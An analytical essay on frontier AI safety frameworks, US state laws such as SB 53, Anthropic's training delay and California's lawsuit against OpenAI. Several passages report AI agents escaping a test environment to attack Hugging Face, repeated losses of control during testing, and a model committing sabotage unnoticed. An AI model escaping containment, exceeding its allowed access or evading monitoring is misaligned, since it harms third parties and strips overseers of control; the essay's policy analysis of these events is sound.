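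The same five developers publish risk assessments with their main models, but the assessments vary more than the frameworks. Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on an earlier model for details. In its document on Grok 4.1, xAI reported no tests of whether the model could automate AI research and did not say which risk level the model had reached. Z.ai published GLM-5's score on a hacking benchmark as a measure of skill, not as part of a risk assessment. Readers could properly compare the dangers of models from perhaps four of the nine companies.

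Halting work clearly fails the test. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have stopped significant work for safety reasons, and both stopped only part of it. OpenAI did so while under pressure from many directions, after its models had attacked another company. Anthropic did so nine months after giving up the promise that might have required it to stop.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice could overlook occasional departures from a rule because other states treated them as breaches. The complaints about Anthropic's rewrite came mainly from researchers, reviewers and bloggers. Rival developers would also have had reason to complain if they had believed they owed each other a pause, but most of them were loosening their own promises instead.

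Outside review is harder to classify because the term covers two practices. One is testing before release, which is fairly common among the leaders: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all let outsiders do it, but on different terms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that their testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access. Both companies decide what their own documents say about the results. OpenAI also said that its outside tests finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff, whereas Meta's finished before such use began.

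The other practice is to let an independent expert check the company's own evaluations and the conclusions it draws from them. The institute found no such review for any of the nine companies' main models. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but each covered only one part of a report. Anthropic has also promised to commission a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its judgements about risk were right.

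### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

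Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although both had signed at Seoul and already let outsiders test their models. The United States and China, which host nearly all the leading developers, did not sign either, so the Paris Call lacks the governments whose support a binding rule would need most.

"Where appropriate" is the kind of phrase that Stelling and colleagues criticised. A signatory that skips outside testing can say it was not appropriate in that case, and the text gives nobody else the right to disagree. The promise to alert other companies about incidents is easier to check, because once an incident becomes public, it will be clear whether the company had warned the others. This promise is more useful than the one on testing and less burdensome for the signatories.

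### Anthropic's delay

By then the discussion had moved from safeguards to the pace of development. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. No company offered to act first, and the Future of Life Institute noted that all of these statements depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under terms that all could verify.

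The attack on Hugging Face in July changed how AI developers talked about the pace of their work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

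On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that its alignment and its protection of model weights were not yet good enough for the next generation. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

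This is a short self-compliance account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required a general pause, so Amodei was explaining how the company had met a standard it had just set for itself. Any developer whose security lags behind its next model could give the same reason. But Amodei did not say what level of security or alignment would be enough to start training, so outsiders cannot tell in January whether Anthropic met its standard or simply stopped waiting.

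In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

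The two figures measure different things. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors did not stop, so a six-week wait for one training run would plausibly postpone the most dangerous models by only days. But Amodei's stated aim was to make Anthropic's own next model safer, and six weeks of work by many additional people could do that even if the field as a whole hardly slowed. The forecast is a good reason to doubt that one company can slow the field alone, but a weaker reason to think the delay pointless.

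Lifland also objects to Amodei's wider plan. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The disagreement depends on how hard it is to align a superintelligent system. A slowdown within the United States might allow a year or two of careful work, which would be enough if the problem is easier, but only an agreement with China could allow a decade.

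Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. He called this an experiment, and he wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of ability, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

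### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over a yardstick

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

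Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next. If it gives every word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, which falls to 2 if the probability is one in two. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave each word.

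The measure has advantages for an agreement because it produces a single number, it applies to any language model, and developers already track it during pretraining. A limit based on it would be far more precise than terms like "severe" or "sufficiently minimize".

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on a measure, but he argued against relying on perplexity. He said it misses much of what makes a model capable, because models also learn from rewards after pretraining, which can make them much better at long tasks without making them better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers towards more of that kind of training. He also thought perplexity was easy to game, since a developer could,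 for instance, report the figure for a version it had deliberately made worse at prediction.

Kaplan's objection is sound but limited. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face by pursuing a goal over a long period, the kind of ability that reward-based training develops. But Kaplan was criticising the proposed measure, not the idea of a common limit, and he published Anthropic's figures, which OpenAI could check and answer.

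### Imitation and bargaining

A developer imitates another when it adopts the other's practice without asking for anything in return. Safety frameworks spread partly through imitation. OpenAI may also have been imitating Anthropic when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary rating, after Anthropic's similar decision on Claude Opus 4. The companies sacrificed little by adopting these practices, since neither had to give up a release.

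Anthropic's delay also invites imitation, because the company has already accepted the drawbacks and did not make the delay conditional on what others do. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company wants others to do the same. None appears to have announced a matching delay in the days that followed, but that is too short a time to prove much.

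OpenAI's proposal is a bargaining position. It binds nobody, including OpenAI, until other developers agree, and the dispute over perplexity is a negotiation about terms. Amodei's waiting period combines the two approaches, since Anthropic has imposed on itself a fraction of what it wants the law to require of everyone. This gives other companies an example and legislators some evidence that a wait is practical, while limiting Anthropic's losses if nobody follows.

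Bargaining is the more promising route to restraint that requires large sacrifices, because each developer can make its own restraint depend on its rivals'. But if five companies kept to an agreed limit because the others did, their conduct would be evidence of the agreement, not of a duty that any of them accepted independently. They could not cite that conduct as a common practice binding a sixth company that had never signed, so that company could release what it liked.

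## Laws that require developers to follow their own published rules

A statute binds companies whether or not they have signed anything. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American statute on advanced AI models. Legislators based it on the safety frameworks that developers were already publishing. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In June 2025 his expert working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which proposed a "trust but verify" approach in which developers, who know most about their models, would design their own safeguards and the state would check what they reported.

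The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that the major developers had voluntarily made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It therefore made reporting mandatory.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about their models at release and report serious incidents, but they do not need a framework and cannot be fined under the law.

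A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

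The law also makes self-compliance accounts compulsory:

- On releasing a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments under the framework, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It may do this in a system card.
- After materially changing the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- If it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.
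- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a company that honestly misreads its own rule could be liable for breaking it, even if it is not liable for misleading the public. This difference would matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI argued that its wording did not express what it had meant.

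Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may not punish safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which are limited to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

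### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill of its own, the RAISE Act. An early version required outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but legislators later removed that requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text,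 the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats almost word for word California's finding that frameworks are an industry best practice.

Illinois followed in July 2026 and was the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California had considered the same requirement in 2025, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but left it out of the final law.

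The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
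| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who owes the full duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Makers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, "in detail" | Publish and follow | Signatories write and follow one, give it to EU officials and publish a summary where needed |
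| Misleading statements | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same | Same | Fines for misleading information given to the Commission |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of them | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
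| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | Attorney general | European Commission |

New York's oversight office, which large developers will fund, can also write rules and consider requiring more disclosure. It could therefore require more precise frameworks without a new statute. California gave no agency a comparable general power over frameworks.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws have created a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers release the same models everywhere. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

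The standard could disappear quickly. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What the laws leave to companies

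Legislators adopted the structure of the companies' frameworks but none of their contents. SB 53 requires a developer to define thresholds and describe its safeguards, but does not specify what either must be. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told *Fortune*. The law also does not require a developer to stop when tests go badly.

A law that requires developers to follow their own published rules gives every developer a reason to keep those rules vague. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model able to help novices make a pathogen until outside testers have tried for 30 days to get past its filters and failed. Another writes that it will "consider appropriate safeguards" for such a model. If both release such models after ten days of testing, only the first has broken the law, although it may well have tested more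 carefully.

The first developer could also change its rule. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. OpenAI took less time than that to release Astra after its first warning about the model. The law leaves unclear whether a developer must follow the old rule until it has published the new one. Anthropic's voluntary policy does not allow a delay in publishing changes.

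Anthropic welcomed SB 53 as a guarantee that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. That is accurate, but a developer can still abandon a commitment if it does so publicly and gives a reason, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### A separate document for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a new framework for the law to enforce instead of using their existing ones. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and was the first major developer to present such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy" that may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as its public summary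 for the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

This division seems to confirm the common worry that a company will promise less once such laws let courts enforce its promises. Comparing OpenAI's two documents is a fairly direct test of this, and the result is mixed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes broader commitments than its Preparedness Framework. It adopts the statute's threshold for severe harm, which is far lower. It adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and a broad category for loss of control. It also has no exception for competition with less careful rivals.

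It commits OpenAI to much less. Its highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of a Critical model almost word for word, but omits the instruction to halt development and attaches no particular consequence to the tier. Its firmest rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels until further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI also says that it "may" seek the views of outside experts.

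When Astra reached the Critical level in August, the instruction to halt was in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had not designated under SB 53. The law still applies to the framework in part, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. But proving that OpenAI misled the public about a halt would be harder than proving that it failed to carry one out.

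Anthropic's case is less clear. Its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which were not among the four dangers rated in its voluntary risk report of February 2026, so here too the legal document seems broader in at least one respect. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy, citing competition. The promise was not in the compliance framework, so no court could have enforced it as part of that framework, and fear of enforcement does not explain the change. If the promise had been in the framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish a justification, which it did anyway.

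OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise kept its wording when SB 53 came into force. The evidence suggests that legal force has not visibly made these companies withdraw promises, but has given them a reason to keep their most demanding promises out of the document that the state can enforce. A fine of $1 million seems too small to explain this by itself. OpenAI's document also has to satisfy the European Commission, whose fines can be far larger, and a proven breach could help someone else who sues, because SB 53 leaves all other legal claims open.

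### The missing risk tiers

A developer can be accused of breaking even a cautiously worded framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes three risk tiers and covers four categories of risk, which are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and Astra in September, but had not assigned any of them a tier in any category.

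OpenAI told *Fortune* it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework.

The accusation depends on reading the company's document together with the statute:

1. OpenAI wrote that before deployment, covered models undergo tests that help to show whether they have reached a new risk tier.
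2. It wrote that it documents the results in a report, which it identifies with the transparency report that SB 53 requires.
3. SB 53 requires that report to be public and to summarise the results of assessments under the framework.

A reader should therefore be able to find a result for each category. But OpenAI never wrote that the result would be a numbered tier, and it promised to estimate risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable".

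For cyberattacks, the omission is mostly a missing label, because the Critical rating that OpenAI gave Astra has nearly the same definition as Tier 3. For manipulation, the complaint about tiers is weak because the document contains no tiers that OpenAI could have assigned. It calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

For loss of control, the document does set out three tiers, though it calls most of them exploratory too, and it lists this risk among those whose severity and probability OpenAI currently estimates. The Midas Project notes that the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The framework covers AI that improves itself, but that is only part of the risk. OpenAI had published relevant evidence, including its finding that Astra could sometimes commit sabotage unnoticed. A Tier 2 model can "reliably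 evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI thought "sometimes" was close enough to "reliably", a judgement it would have recorded by assigning Astra a tier.

The Midas Project has a good case on loss of control, though a court might accept the scattered findings in the system card as a summary of results. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, but the penalty would be small either way. OpenAI would pay at most $3 million if each release counts as one violation, and at most $12 million if each category in each release does. The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself, and California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over its published assurances.

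### The attack the law did not cover

SB 53 did not require a report when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. State officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. An incident also counts if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm.

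The law's remaining category comes closest to covering what OpenAI's models did, since it requires no injury. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's models defeated its controls during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not escape. But finding a flaw in the software that confines a model is not obviously deception.

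OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing as well (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

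A year earlier, OpenAI had wanted California to require less of developers. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom on the company's behalf to treat any developer that signed the EU Code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as complying with state law. Legislators agreed only to let the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. By August 2026, OpenAI had already faced the embarrassment of disclosing its own incident, and a new duty would also apply to its rivals, so it had little to lose by asking for one.

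It would still improve the law, but the definition is the important part. SB 53 already applies to models in training, and its incident-reporting duty is not limited to released models. The Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported because the law's test is whether anyone was injured, while OpenAI's wording covers what the model could have done. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter original bill, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original.

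### Whether anyone verifies

The main argument for "trust but verify" laws is that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence in the meantime. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* adds that yearly reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports keep officials informed continuously, whereas a licence would give them only one chance to look.

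So far California relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Its officials receive summaries that the companies write. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the quarterly summaries, and will see only anonymised totals of incidents, starting in January 2027. Lehane argued in 2025 that a state cannot verify much anyway, because serious testing needs sensitive information and national security expertise that only federal or international bodies have. That is a fair point about weapons-related tests, but it applies less to checking whether a company followed its own rules, which mostly requires access to the company's records.

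From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers to hire an auditor to check whether they follow their own published rules. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", and explains any material deviation. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, and may redact it, including in the copies it gives to the state.

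An audit of this kind would have caught a missing risk assessment, but it would not catch a weak promise, because the auditor checks the company only against its own rules. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Few people have the expertise for this work, and AI companies want to hire them too. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

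## California's 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's published assurances

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and what the company had told the public about its safeguards. He cited two laws that are much older than SB 53 and were not written for AI. Under these laws, a company can be liable if what it publishes about its safety work misleads people, though neither law requires it to publish anything.

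### What the state alleges

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment.

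The state objects to three assurances in particular. It alleges that OpenAI told the public that:

- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage;
- it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

The state alleges that these statements are misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was too weak. No general law requires a company to follow its internal policies, but breaking them can make its public description of its work untrue.

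The state was paraphrasing OpenAI in that list, and the case may depend on the company's exact words. OpenAI acknowledged after the attack that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. That admission strongly supports the state's case if OpenAI had promised to monitor all its models, but gives it little support if the promise covered only the models its staff were using. The state also complains that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it was testing. That is weak evidence of deception, because the Preparedness Framework openly calls for testing versions that rarely refuse.

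California Attorney General Bonta's office had served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI then admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is hard to judge severity from this number, because it might include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company. The state also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of these incidents and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

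OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. OpenAI also said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

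The state wants an injunction against the practices it describes, an order to remove the danger, and civil penalties. The penalties would punish OpenAI but would not compensate Hugging Face.

### A public claim has to be true

The first law Bonta cites is California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. In an ordinary fraud suit, the victim must show that the speaker knew the statement was false, and that the victim relied on it and suffered a loss. Under section 17200, the state need only show that the practice is likely to deceive members of the public, so an honest mistake can be enough.

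The most relevant precedent is a lawsuit against Nike. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' factories in Asia with press releases and letters to newspapers and university presidents, stating among other things that the workers received lawful wages. These were self-compliance accounts, since Nike had adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under section 17200, claiming that the statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate and that the constitutional right to free speech protected its statements.

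In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled against Nike by four votes to three. The majority held that a company's factual statements about its own operations are commercial speech when it directs them to an audience that includes its customers, and that the state may punish commercial speech that is false or misleading. Nike settled in 2003, before any court had decided whether its statements were true. The ruling makes it harder for OpenAI to defend its safety posts as only contributions to a debate about AI. Many of OpenAI's customers are businesses that give its agents access to their own systems, so they have reason to care whether the company can control those agents. This would weaken any argument by OpenAI that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how its maker isolates test computers.

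Deception law requires a company's words to match its conduct, and the company can comply by changing either. A developer that claims constant oversight of its tests but has none can introduce oversight or delete the claim. This limits how far deception law can turn promises into standards. A court may order more under the law's ban on "unfair" practices, but that order would rest on the danger of the conduct, not on the promise.

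An agreement with a regulator is firmer than a published assurance, because the company cannot change its terms by editing its website. Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, he signed a binding agreement with the company that required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

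### Why the state may have avoided SB 53

The title page of the complaint cites section 17200 and a provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because section 17200's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a court treat a breach of almost any other statute as a breach of that section.

Bonta had practical reasons not to lead with SB 53. Its ban on misleading statements would probably require the state to connect assurances about test environments to a catastrophe on the scale the statute defines, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The ban's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith could also protect OpenAI, whereas an honest mistake can violate section 17200.

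SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500, but a court may count a separate violation each time a misleading message reached someone. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a court counted OpenAI's statements similarly, the total could far exceed anything likely under SB 53.

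### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is something that harms the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are foul smells and blocked roads. A public nuisance claim does not require anyone to have been misled, and the section Bonta cites lets public officials have the nuisance removed. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

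OpenAI could object that an attack that has ended is not a continuing nuisance. The figure of more than 80 incidents helps the state here, since it suggests a recurring danger. OpenAI might also argue that nuisance law was never meant for software. Courts have disagreed about similar extensions of nuisance law. In 2017 a California appeals court held three paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

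OpenAI's warnings matter more to this claim than its reassurances, which the state treats as false. The state cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade as evidence that it knew the danger.

### When one developer's safeguards become another's standard

Other states have added claims of negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its Attorney General alleged that the company had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, two of the suit's ten claims are for negligence and four are for deceptive and unfair practices. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Many of their claims resembled those they had recently settled with Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits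 Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

The usual practice of similar companies is evidence of what care was reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question. In the leading American case, two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners had not yet supplied receivers, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs unseaworthy for lack of them, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

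Part of OpenAI's defence is that every major laboratory struggles to contain its agents. If so, that is evidence that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but under the *Hooper* ruling a court could still find that all of them were careless. This defence doesn't help against the charge of deception, because a false statement by OpenAI would still be false if its competitors had the same problem.

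The ruling also shows how one developer's published safeguards could be used against another. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes the usual route, in which companies respond consistently to a recognised risk, experts approve, and the response becomes common enough to count as best practice, which plaintiffs can then invoke in court. The *Hooper* ruling offers a shorter route, because the court did not require a custom of using receivers. It was enough that some tug owners had already installed them, which proved that the device was available and affordable.

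Suppose a smaller developer tests agents without monitoring them, and the agents escape and disable a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could cite OpenAI's account of how it monitored Astra, including its estimate that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used. In a later case, from 1947, Hand proposed that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the tests used $10 million of computing, monitoring them would have cost about $2 million. If monitoring would have removed a one per cent chance of a $500 million loss, it was worth $5 million, so leaving it out was careless by Hand's test.

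The smaller developer would reply that it lacks OpenAI's staff, that its models are weaker, and that nobody can estimate *P* that precisely. These are good arguments, and a court would probably hear experts on each. But the developer would not have had to make them if OpenAI had kept its methods private.

A rule of evidence makes this effect uneven. California, like most of the United States, does not let plaintiffs prove negligence by showing that the defendant improved its safeguards after an accident, because companies might otherwise hesitate to improve them. The rule generally protects only the company that made the improvement. Plaintiffs could therefore cite the safeguards OpenAI introduced in August to show that a rival was negligent, but not to show that OpenAI was negligent in July.

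Internal policies can also count as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although breaking one is not automatically negligent. Some American courts are reluctant to hold a company to internal rules that are stricter than the law, since that would penalise it for setting high standards.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission also enforces a federal law against deception. A statement breaks that law if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Commission has applied this to voluntary promises since the early years of the web. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of misdescribing how it used its members' information. GeoCities had published a privacy policy even though no general federal law required one.

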